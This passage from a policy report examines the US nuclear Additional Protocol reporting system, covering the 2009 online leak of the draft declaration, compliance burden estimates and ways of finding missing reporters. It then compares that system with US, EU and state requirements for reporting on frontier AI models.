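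The government practised for visits before the Protocol took effect. The Idaho National Laboratory, an Energy Department site, held tabletop exercises and hosted a mock visit (Joe and Hoiland, 2009, *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force*). Such exercises can train staff to escort inspectors and protect sensitive information, but they are less useful for learning how a private owner would react to a fax requiring an answer within four hours.

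The 2010 visits may not have tested this either. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 70-1201/2010-003* (2010) shows that AREVA's plant had an NRC licence that year, so the NRC probably led the visit there. The Boyertown plant appears to have once belonged to the chemical company Cabot. The NRC's *Renewal of Source Materials License No. SMB-920* describes Cabot's licence to hold up to 360 metric tons of natural uranium and thorium at its plant in the town. If that licence still applied in 2010, the NRC probably led both visits, which would mean that BIS had still not taken inspectors to a company under its own rules by 2021.

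## How is company information kept confidential, and what went wrong in 2009?

The U.S. government collects little detail from companies and exempts their reports from public records requests. The IAEA must keep its copy of the declaration secret. In May 2009, before the IAEA had received the first American declaration, the Government Printing Office (GPO) published a 266-page draft of it on the GPO website.

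### What protects a company's report

A leaked report would reveal little about how a company works, because the forms require so little information. If the zirconium tube factory's report for 2027 leaked, the most useful thing competitors would learn is that the factory made 52 of the 60 tons it could have made. They would then know it had room for more orders, which the company might want to hide while negotiating prices.

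Section 231 of the Act exempts everything the government acquires under the Act or the Protocol, including what officials learn during an inspectors' visit, from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, so a competitor could try to obtain the factory's forms from BIS. Without Section 231, FOIA would still let BIS withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but BIS would have to decide whether each record qualified. Section 231 does not specify how officials should mark or store the information, and it does not expressly forbid them to publish it.

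Article 15 of the Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Report Forms*, the United States and the other members of the IAEA's Board of Governors periodically review and approve this regime. The United States can also reject individual inspectors and use managed access to hide secrets from those it admits. But Article 15 doesn't bind the American officials who handle the same information before the IAEA receives it.

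### If information leaks

The Bureau of Industry and Security assures companies that the IAEA and its employees may face legal proceedings if they disclose confidential information without permission. But only the IAEA can withdraw an inspector's immunity in cases of abuse. Because a company is not a party to the Protocol, it would probably have to persuade the U.S. government to take up its complaint.

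The Act gives a company even less recourse against an American official. It sets no penalty for an official who mishandles a report and provides no compensation for the company.

More general laws give companies some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under that statute, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. This helps a company that learns of a planned release in time to stop it, but is of little use once the information is online.

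### Who decides what is confidential?

The only respondent to the draft rules of 2008 asked who decides what is confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the decision "in the first instance" to the owner or operator. This applied only to visits, so the tube factory cannot leave its output off Form AP-5 by calling the figure confidential. The respondent's own site was under the NRC's jurisdiction, so BIS advised it to ask the NRC about managed access.

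The respondent also feared that export reports would reveal the components of enrichment equipment. Leaving these reports to the NRC did not fully address this fear, because exporters still had to report the equipment. BIS said the NRC would give exporters a list of categories to use, which might keep some technical detail out of the reports, but it did not promise that sensitive components would be exempt.

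### What the president must send to Congress

Before the first declaration, the president had to send Congress a list of everything he intended to declare. The yearly notices since then list only additions and removals. Both kinds of notice are due at least 60 days before the declaration, and each time the president must certify that appropriate measures will protect information of direct national security significance during inspections. Under section 275, he must also notify Congress when the IAEA reports to the United States on its visits.

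These provisions let Congress check that the executive branch is not about to give away military secrets. They do not require a similar certification for commercial secrets or specify how Congress should protect the list.

In 2009 the government sent Congress the full draft declaration, including diagrams of buildings, rather than just a list. Officials wanted lawmakers to see exactly what the IAEA would receive.

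### How the draft reached the internet

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the events at the request of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. According to its report, *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), the problems began with the labels.

The Energy Department and the NRC had marked their contributions "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified information that only people who need it should see. NRC officials even carried their contribution to the Commerce Department on a disc instead of sending it electronically. Commerce then combined the material in a database that used IAEA software. The software stamped nearly every page "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", the IAEA's highest classification. That label has no legal significance in the United States, and the software did not let Commerce add an American one.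 Officials could have printed the pages, stamped them by hand and scanned them, but saw no need because they assumed the document would never become public.

Commerce sent the draft to the State Department on 17 April. State did not use the label "Official Use Only", so it labelled the contents "Sensitive but Unclassified". It also drafted a message for President Barack Obama to send to Congress, which the White House also published. The message repeated State's label and described the information as exempt from disclosure under "section 552 of title 5", the legal citation for FOIA. It did not mention FOIA by name, and it contained no request for Congress to keep the draft private.

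The National Security Council gave the message and the draft to the White House clerks without clear instructions. The clerks, who transmit only unclassified documents to Congress, delivered both to the House of Representatives on 5 May. The House parliamentarian read the one-page message but not the draft. He believed Congress could publish an unclassified document and ordered it printed.

The House's executive communications clerk was less sure. She locked the draft in a safe and asked four offices for advice:

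- The journal clerk told her, by her account, that she could print it because it was unclassified.
- The director of the House Security Office told her to ask the IAEA and the White House.
- An IAEA official in New York told her that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration.
- The White House Clerk's Office confirmed that the draft was unclassified. She remembered the office using this as a reason to print it, but White House lawyers told GAO that it had given no advice on printing.

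According to GAO, nobody referred her to the departments that had compiled the draft. On 6 May she ordered GPO to print it by seven the next morning. GPO's staff proofread the president's message twice, checking for typing errors but not for meaning, and scanned the other 266 pages. The draft was online on 7 May.

*Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites*, by GPO's inspector general (Ogden, 2009), found that neither the clerk nor the people she consulted had recognised the citation to FOIA, and that GPO's own staff did not understand its significance. Understanding it would not have settled whether to print the document because, as GAO pointed out, FOIA governs how agencies respond to requests for information. Congress is not an agency, and nobody had made a request. Article 15 could not help either, because the IAEA did not yet have the declaration. A disclosure exemption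 lets an agency refuse a competitor's request for a document, but it does not stop officials from mishandling it.

### Twenty-six days online

A non-profit group found the draft on 1 June and posted it on its own website. The next day, a Commerce Department lawyer demanded that GPO take the draft down. According to Ogden, GPO replied that only its customer, the House, could order the removal. The House clerk soon telephoned with the order, and GPO removed the file.

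PBS News Hour's *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web* (2009) gave the release date as Monday, 1 June, which made the exposure seem much shorter than it was. GPO had also printed more than 900 copies and shipped about 240 to Congress and federal agencies. It recalled these, and by December it had around 670 copies in a safe. It could not recall the digital copies, and GAO still found the document on several websites in October. The State Department persuaded at least one site to remove it.

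### What the draft exposed

The draft described hundreds of civil nuclear facilities and activities and contained 14 diagrams. One showed the layout of a storage area for highly enriched uranium at the Energy Department's Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and the text gave the building and vault numbers. Another showed a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site. Eleven were for eight NRC-licensed commercial sites, four with reactors and four that made fuel. A diagram of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida identified the building that held spent fuel.

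The leak also exposed some commercial information. NRC officials told GAO that the draft included facilities' actual annual production, whereas the public could normally see only the maximum each plant's licence allowed. A rival could compare the two figures to estimate how busy a plant was. The draft did not contain detailed designs or research results, because the government had never asked companies to report them. A similar leak could harm AI companies far more if their declarations described unreleased systems in detail.

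### How serious was it?

The declaration covered civil activities, but some of them took place at sites such as Y-12, which also makes weapons components. News reports carried two conflicting descriptions of the listed sites, and neither was quite right. The Washington Times (2009) called them "nuclear-weapons-related", while an Energy Department official told the Associated Press that none was directly part of the weapons infrastructure, as reported in SC Magazine's *List of U.S. nuclear facilities inadvertently posted on website*.

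Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called the document a "virtual treasure map". David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told The Washington Times that the government should not have released it. But an American official said it contained nothing that compromised national security, according to MPR News' *US accidentally releases secret list of nuclear sites* (2009).

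Officials from Commerce, the Energy Department and the NRC later gave GAO the same assurance. They said that most of the information was already public and that they had checked the draft several times for national security secrets before it went to Congress. But they also considered the draft sensitive, because it gathered information from many places into a single document that someone planning an attack could use. Energy and State Department officials also worried that other governments could look for gaps in the declaration and press the IAEA to inspect American facilities more thoroughly, which would leave its inspectors less time for countries such as Iran.

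The Federation of American Scientists, which had found the draft, criticised GAO in its post *GAO* for accepting that the document was sensitive even though its publication had done no harm. The criticism has some merit, since GAO reported no actual damage. But seven months without known damage is weak evidence that the combined list was safe, and the agencies relied on their earlier reviews rather than formally assessing the effects of its release.

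They did ask the listed facilities to check their security. The NRC and the Agreement States notified every licensee in the draft. Of the facilities the NRC regulates directly, only Turkey Point expressed concern, and its operators decided their existing security was sufficient. The Energy Department did not increase security at any of its sites.

Pelosi had asked GAO about national security, and GAO did not assess whether any company had lost business because competitors saw its production figures.

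### Which recommendations did the government carry out?

GAO blamed no single office. It made four recommendations and later published what became of them.

| Recommendation | Responsible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an agreement on how to designate, mark and handle sensitive information for the IAEA | Commerce, Energy and State departments; NRC | Not carried out |
| State clearly whether Congress may print and publish what it receives | State Department | Carried out |
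| Consider revising White House guidance and practices, and train staff | Executive Office of the President | Recorded as not carried out |
| Adopt the GPO inspector general's recommendations | GPO | Carried out |

The State Department's change most directly addresses the confusion of 2009. Its cover letter to Congress now includes the instruction that "none of the enclosed documents should be printed, posted on any website". According to GAO, State officials also said that each page of the declaration is now labeled "Official Use Only" at the top and bottom. A House clerk would no longer need to know what section 552 was to see that the draft should not be published.

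GPO added a field for sensitive material to its order forms, wrote procedures for handling such material and trained its staff. With these steps, GPO could catch a document that a customer forgot to mark as sensitive. Ogden admitted that his recommendations might not have prevented the 2009 publication, because the House clerk appeared to have checked the order thoroughly.

The four agencies did not complete the agreement, although the NRC (2010) told Senator Joseph Lieberman that it agreed with GAO's recommendations. The State Department said that the agencies had coordinated, so they may well follow common practices without a formal document. The White House's response is even less clear. GAO closed that recommendation because it could not get any information about it, so the White House may still have made changes.

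## How many report, what does it cost them, and how are missing reporters found?

For 2022, 63 locations and 11 sites of nuclear facilities sent the government detailed reports. In 2008, BIS had expected 129 places to report. It estimated that the paperwork for 2022 took 920 hours, or about 12 hours for each place. BIS could use mining, licensing and research funding records to look for places that should have reported, but it has no such records for private laboratories that work on enrichment without nuclear material.

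### The 2008 estimate

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must estimate how many hours people will spend on an information collection ("burden hours") and get OMB's approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a combined estimate for its own 2008 rules and the NRC's. It expected reports from 119 locations and 10 sites, which would take a total of 3,357 hours and cost $139,142 each year.

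| Task | How BIS calculated it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 2,161 hours at $37.20, plus 20% overhead | 2,161 | $96,467 |
| Inspectors' visits | Two visits of 576 hours each | 1,153 | $32,070 |
| Compliance reviews | 25 requests of 1.7 hours each, at the same rate as reporting | 43 | $1,897 |
| Storing records | 1.5 square feet of office space for each of 129 places, at $45 a square foot | – | $8,708 |

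The average place would spend just under 17 hours a year on its reports. All four tasks together would cost it $1,079.

BIS put the cost of an hour, including overhead, at $44.64 for reporting but only about $28 for visits, and did not explain the difference. At the reporting rate, the two visits would cost about $51,500 instead of $32,070, and the average for all 129 places would rise to about $1,230.

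The average is also misleading because only two places a year would bear the cost of a visit. Each visit would take more than 14 working weeks of one employee's time. The other 127 places would spend about $830 each. The IAEA had made only two visits by 2021, so most of the expected cost of visits never arose.

BIS also had to consider whether the rules would hurt small businesses. It could not sort the 129 by size, so it assumed that all were small, although it believed that most had more than 500 employees. It concluded that $1,079 was a small part of a typical small business's revenue. Assuming that all were small was cautious, but BIS did not discuss what a $16,035 visit would mean for a workshop with five employees.

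The 2008 rule also gives 156 respondents, again without explanation. The number equals the 129 places plus two visits and 25 compliance requests, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apparently counted each visit and each request as another respondent. The BIS handbook for locations gives 129 respondents for the same hours and cost.

### Why 549 respondents are not 549 companies

The number of respondents jumped to 500 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol Report Forms* (2014). The bureau repeated that number in August 2020 and in its August 2023 notice. It raised the number to 549 in its December 2023 notice but left the hours unchanged.

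| Date | Respondents | Burden hours |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 129 or 156 | 3,357 |
| May 2014 | 500 | 844 |
| August 2020 | 500 | 920 |
| August 2023 | 500 | 920 |
| December 2023 | 549 | 920 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, the 2023 document that justifies the collection to OMB, counts 63 locations and 11 sites, 74 places in all. Of the locations, 37 fell under BIS's rules and 26 under the NRC's. These counts give a very different picture from the earlier figures, which on their own suggest that four times as many companies now report as BIS expected in 2008.

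The number of companies is probably smaller still. Companies sent 63 contact forms, one for each location, but only 32 certifications, perhaps because a company with several locations signed once for all of them.

It is not clear what the 549 respondents are. They may be individual forms, since BIS's time per response, 23 minutes to six hours, matches the times for single forms. But the tables in the supporting statement list only 308 forms. The tables have no row for the No Changes Report, so those reports could account for some of the difference.

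In the same document, BIS uses "100 respondents" to calculate the cost of storing records. The other 26 might be places that filed only a No Changes Report, but BIS does not say so. The 2014 notice gives a similarly puzzling annual cost of $5,400, which is exactly what BIS's 2008 formula would produce for storing the records of 80 places.

The best count of places that filed detailed reports for 2022 is therefore 74, and the real number of reporters may be closer to 100. OMB can approve a collection for at most three years, so BIS will need a new approval around the end of 2026.

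### What the 920 hours include

The 2023 estimate covers only the time spent on forms, while the 2008 estimate also included hours for visits and compliance reviews. The 2023 estimate is therefore best compared with the 2,161 hours that BIS expected companies to spend on reporting in 2008.

| Who reported for 2022 | Places | Forms | Hours | Hours per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations under BIS's rules | 37 | 115 | 270 | 7 |
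| Locations under the NRC's rules | 26 | 85 | 121 | 5 |
| Sites under the NRC's rules | 11 | 108 | 530 | 48 |

Government-backed research accounted for two-thirds of the reporting time for BIS's own locations, because BIS allowed six hours for each of the 30 research forms. The locations also sent 16 forms on mines and 11 on manufacturing.

BIS multiplied the number of forms by the average time per form that companies had given in an earlier survey, and some of these averages rest on very few answers. The six-hour average for a research form comes from two answers, four hours and eight hours. For the manufacturing form, one company estimated 10 minutes, another three hours and a third four hours. BIS used the average of 143 minutes, but a company's actual time may depend heavily on whether it already records its output and capacity in a usable format.

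The total for sites seems too high because of a copying error. Sites told BIS that the form describing a building took 180 or 132 minutes, an average of 156, but BIS's calculation uses 360 minutes. That is the average for the research form in the same row of the table for locations. The difference adds about 250 hours across the 74 building forms that sites sent.

The table for sites also lists 3,293 minutes for 11 contact forms, but at the 48.6 minutes BIS assumes for each, they would take 535 minutes. Correcting these two mistakes and a smaller one in the manufacturing row reduces the sites' total from 530 hours to about 237, and the total for all 74 places from 920 hours to about 627.

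Another reason to doubt the 920 hours is that BIS says it calculated them from the forms for 2022 but had already published the same total in August 2020. The totals could match by chance, or BIS may have reused some older numbers.

Even without corrections, 920 hours is less than half of what BIS expected companies to spend on reporting in 2008. Fewer places reported, and BIS notes that sites' work fell sharply after the first year because their reports changed little. A site must describe its buildings in full once, but can reuse most of the description later.

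The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no cost for the 920 hours. In its handbook for sites, it gave a cost of $43,205 a year for the earlier total of 844 hours, or about $51 an hour. At that rate, the average location under BIS's own rules would spend less than $400 a year on its forms.

### The NRC's larger estimate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a separate information collection with far more hours and far fewer respondents. The NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), published in April, lists 11 respondents who together need 4,026 hours a year, or 366 hours each. Four months earlier, the NRC had expected 10 respondents and 3,234 hours, according to PRIA's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* (2025), a summary on a website that tracks federal notices.

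Most of the tasks in this collection come from the older safeguards agreement. They include nuclear material accounting, inspections and immediate notice to the NRC if material may have gone missing. The collection also covers about six organisations in U.S. Caribbean territories, which have their own safeguards agreement. Visits under the Additional Protocol are only one item on the list, and the notice does not give their share of the hours.

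Adding the NRC's 4,026 hours to BIS's 920 would therefore greatly exaggerate the time the Protocol requires. A zirconium tube factory without an NRC licence has no nuclear material to account for, so it does none of this accounting.

### Costs the estimates leave out

In 2008 BIS defined the burden as the time spent reading instructions, finding and maintaining data, and completing and checking the forms. It did not list legal advice or staff training, which could easily cost more than the forms themselves. For example, three hours of advice from an outside lawyer at $400 an hour would cost $1,200, more than BIS's average for the whole year.

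Working out whether the rules apply may take longer than reporting. A university might have to ask dozens of research groups about their work before it files a single research form. BIS based its 2023 estimate on submitted forms, so the estimate leaves out the time spent by any university or company that studied the rules and correctly concluded that it had nothing to report.

Companies have said little in public about these costs. The only respondent to the draft rules of 2008 wrote about confidentiality, and nobody commented on the notice of August 2023. Their silence may mean that the burden is light, since a company that spends a day a year on its forms has little reason to complain. It could also mean that few companies follow notices about such a small paperwork requirement, or that some have never heard of the rules.

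According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Proposes Shift to Electronic Reporting for Certain Nuclear Activities* (2021), BIS expected the reporting burden to "remain essentially unchanged" in the short term under online filing because companies would have to set up accounts and learn the system. After that, BIS predicted "at least a modest reduction" in hours.

### What the government spends

The government's costs are much higher than the companies'. BIS put the annual cost to itself and the NRC at $1,087,203 in 2023:

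- $800,000 for maintaining and supporting the computer system;
- $149,885 for two half-time employees at the Commerce Department;
- $137,318 for one full-time employee at the NRC.

The government's spending covers receiving, checking, combining and storing the reports, and arranging inspectors' visits. It comes to more than $14,000 for each of the 74 places. Even at $100 an hour, the companies' 920 hours would cost less than a tenth of what the government spends.

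Much of this spending does not depend on how many companies report, because the government would need a secure database and people to run it whether it received 20 reports or 200. The total leaves out other agencies' work, such as the Defense Department's security reviews.

The two half-time employees at Commerce are equivalent to one full-time employee. If they also have to look for companies that failed to report, they can hardly investigate many.

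### How BIS looks for missing reporters

Before it issued the rules, BIS needed to know how many reports to expect. The Commerce Department's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security therefore studied how many American companies and organisations would have to report, and the NRC reviewed the activities of its licensees. Together they found 119 locations and 10 sites that would "potentially" have a duty. Most of the organisations belonged to one of four groups:

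- colleges and universities;
- makers of nuclear fuel and electricity companies;
- mining and milling companies;
- companies and contractors that do research, manufacturing or construction.

The study gives a rough benchmark. The 74 places that filed detailed reports for 2022 are 57 percent of the 129 it predicted, and the 100 respondents in the storage calculation would be 78 percent. The shortfall does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because the office may have counted companies whose work turned out not to be reportable, and some mines and research projects have surely ended since 2008. BIS did not publish the names or a breakdown by activity, so outsiders cannot tell which expected reporters are missing.

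The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to reach companies directly. Before the rules took effect, it produced a leaflet telling colleges and universities that they might have to report research. Its list of outreach material, *U.S. Additional Protocol Informational Publications*, includes an overview for the mining industry. In 2023 BIS said that it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also held seminars.

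Outreach works best for organisations that already watch the Commerce Department. A uranium mining company probably has a regulatory adviser who will recognise the Protocol's name, but a materials laboratory that starts making very pure graphite may have no reason to attend a seminar on nuclear safeguards.

### Compliance requests and old records

BIS can write to anyone subject to the APR and ask for information to check whether they have followed the reporting and record-keeping rules. The recipient has 30 calendar days to reply. BIS expected to send 25 of these requests a year. If it spread them evenly over the 129 expected reporters, each would receive one about every five years.

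BIS evidently expected short answers, since it estimated that each would take 1.7 hours. A factory could send copies of its production records in that time but could hardly prepare for a full audit. The 2023 supporting statement does not give the number of requests BIS has sent.

BIS can also send a request to a company that has never reported, if it suspects that the company should have. For example, if BIS reads in a trade magazine that a company has started making control rods, it could ask what the company makes and since when. But as BIS described the rule in 2008, only those subject to the APR must answer. A company that does no reportable work could ignore the request, so BIS could not treat a company's silence as proof of a violation.

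If BIS doubts a report, it can ask to see and copy the documents behind it. A company must keep these for three years after the report is due or filed, whichever is later. The zirconium tube factory's report for 2026 is due on 31 January 2027. If the factory files on 15 January, it must keep its production logs until 31 January 2030. If it files ten days late, on 10 February, it must keep them until 10 February 2030.

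This rule is much more useful for checking reports than for finding missing ones. It covers the material a company "used to prepare" a report, and a company that never prepared one has no such material. The company may still have invoices or laboratory notebooks, but the APR do not clearly require it to keep them, so the most useful evidence may be gone if BIS discovers a research project five years after it ended.

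### Comparing reports with other records

BIS explained in 2023 why several other government data sources could not replace its forms. It did not say that it compares those sources with the reports it receives. But even incomplete data can reveal a missing report. If the Mine Safety and Health Administration lists a working uranium mine whose operator has not sent BIS a form, BIS can call that operator.

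| Activity | Records BIS could compare | Main gap in those records |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Mine safety records; the Energy Department's survey of uranium production | Permanently closed mines |
| Concentration plants | Licensing records of the NRC and Agreement States | The federal government cannot directly obtain what plants report to the Agreement States |
| Research with government backing | Funding records of the Energy Department and the NRC | Projects that other agencies fund or authorise |
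| Exports of listed equipment | NRC export licences | Exports under a general licence, for which a company does not have to apply |
| Manufacturing for American customers | Purchasing records of nuclear plants | Customers outside the nuclear industry |
| Private enrichment research without nuclear material | No other federal collection | The whole activity |

The tables for 2022 contain no export forms, although exporters have to report listed equipment every quarter. Listed equipment may not have left the country that year, BIS may have left export forms out of its count, or exporters may have failed to report. The NRC could narrow this down by comparing its licences with shipping records.

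The IAEA could also find a missing reporter when it compares national declarations. These comparisons led to no company reports for 2022, since the tables contain no import confirmations or supplemental reports. The IAEA may have found nothing to question, or it may have spent its time on other countries.

### Can BIS show that its coverage is complete?

BIS could come close for uranium mines, which are hard to hide, need permits and appear in several sets of records. It could match its forms with these records and explain every difference. With help from the Agreement States, it could do much the same for plants that hold a licence.

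Missing reporters are harder to find in government-funded research, because a grant record may not show whether a project counts as fuel-cycle research or whether it used nuclear material. BIS could still ask the recipients of all relevant Energy Department grants about their projects. It could then count how many were reportable and how many of those had been reported.

BIS could also use two separately compiled lists to estimate how many places appear on neither. Suppose 40 laboratories have reported, and a search of scientific papers and patents finds 20 laboratories with reportable work. If 16 of those 20 have reported, the reporting rate would be about 80 percent, which suggests about 50 laboratories in total, including about six on neither list. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way.

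The method assumes that being on one list does not make a laboratory more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful here, because a laboratory that publishes its work is probably also easier for BIS to reach, while a secretive start-up may appear on neither list. The true reporting rate could therefore be well below 80 percent.

BIS has few records it can use to find companies doing private enrichment research without nuclear material. Customs or export records might show that a company bought special steel or machine tools abroad, but there is no similar federal record of what it buys from American suppliers. BIS may learn of the project only if the company reports it or someone else tells BIS about it.

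## Which AI companies already have to report to a government?

In December 2026, developers of the largest AI models had to report to the European Commission and to California. New York and Illinois were due to add their own reporting requirements on 1 January 2027. The U.S. federal government had no comparable requirement. A 2023 executive order had required developers to report to BIS, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS could make the requirement a standing rule.

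### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training of these models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
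- who owned and held the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and other flaws.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that could easily be modified to do so. A company may not know whether a model meets this definition until it has trained and tested the model. The order therefore used the amount of computation in training as the test until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. It covered any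 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (simple calculations such as an addition or a multiplication), or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training on that scale would probably take several weeks. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model, even if they had not yet tried.

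Biden also told the department to propose rules that would require American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for malicious hacking. He relied on emergency economic powers for these rules and on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the developers' own reports. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, describes the DPA as a Cold War-era law that grants the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

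On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models.

### What BIS proposed in September 2024

A survey collects information once, and BIS wanted regular reports. It published its plan on 11 September 2024 in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The contact for questions worked in the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which had also estimated the number of nuclear reporters before 2008.

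BIS kept the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applied it to any AI model, dangerous or not. It planned a separate survey for biological models. For clusters, it kept the 10²⁰ threshold, raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. A company could therefore not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings joined by a fast enough link.

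The procedure had up to five steps:

1. The company notifies BIS by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months. Notifications are due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions on the topics in Biden's order, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it after BIS points this out.
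4. If BIS needs something clarified, the company has seven days to reply, but can ask for more time.
5. Once the company has nothing left to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters.

BIS evidently wanted to know about large AI projects while there was still time to respond. If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company that decided in March to begin a large training run on 1 September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, three months before training began. Under the APR, a company that started a new activity on 1 September would not have had to report it until 31 January 2026.

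The seven confirmations address a weakness of the nuclear system. If a company notified BIS once and then sent nothing, BIS would know that a filing was missing and could contact the company. The confirmations would not have helped BIS find a company that had never notified it.

BIS expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, compared with about 12 hours for each place that reports nuclear activities. The AI reports would have taken longer because companies would have had to explain their security measures and hand over their test results, whereas a nuclear laboratory can describe its research in a sentence.

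### Confidentiality and the legal basis

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It wanted to see tests covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself. A leaked report could show a thief which models were worth stealing and how well each company guarded them.

The DPA protects this kind of information better than the 2006 Act protects nuclear reports. It bars officials from publishing confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. An official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year, whereas the 2006 Act sets no such penalty. A company that willfully failed to answer would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison for those responsible, or both.

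Public comments were open until 11 October. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), a submission by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, recommended that BIS go further, with broader reporting on red-team tests and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. The registry would have given BIS a separate record to compare with companies' reports. BIS has no such record for much of the nuclear industry.

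The plan's legal basis was open to challenge. The DPA lets the president demand information needed to administer the law, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS tied every question to that purpose. It wanted safety test results, for example, because an unreliable model in a weapon or a military vehicle could kill someone. But the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that earlier studies of this kind had each surveyed an industry once, while BIS wanted to collect information indefinitely.

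A company might have argued that the reporting requirement was safety regulation, which Congress had not authorised. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that argument some support by calling the reports vital, in its own announcement, for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". But the DPA's wording is broad, and a government that buys AI models for military use has an obvious reason to ask whether they are safe.

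### Revocation and voluntary disclosure

BIS's proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

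On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. One of its two main parts deals with the voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" to the government before their public release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order does not require a licence or advance approval. The government may learn a great deal from companies that cooperate, but a company can choose not to disclose a model.

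The same is true of the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would not be breaking the law.

### The European Union

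The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The cluster in the earlier calculation could perform that many operations in about 28 hours.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the notification may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk if the developer has not notified it, and it publishes a list of models that pose systemic risk.

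Developers must then report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from developers, and fine those that ignore the demand or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

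The Commission can impose these fines for negligence as well as for deliberate violations, whereas BIS can penalise only willful ones.

The duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An American company that sells in Europe must therefore notify EU officials of a model that it doesn't have to report to any US federal agency. A model that a company uses only internally in the United States could fall outside the European rules.

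### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to these large developers.

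New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so a Californian company with no office in the state can still be covered. Computing power used for fine-tuning and other later changes counts along with that used for the original training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would exceed the computing threshold.

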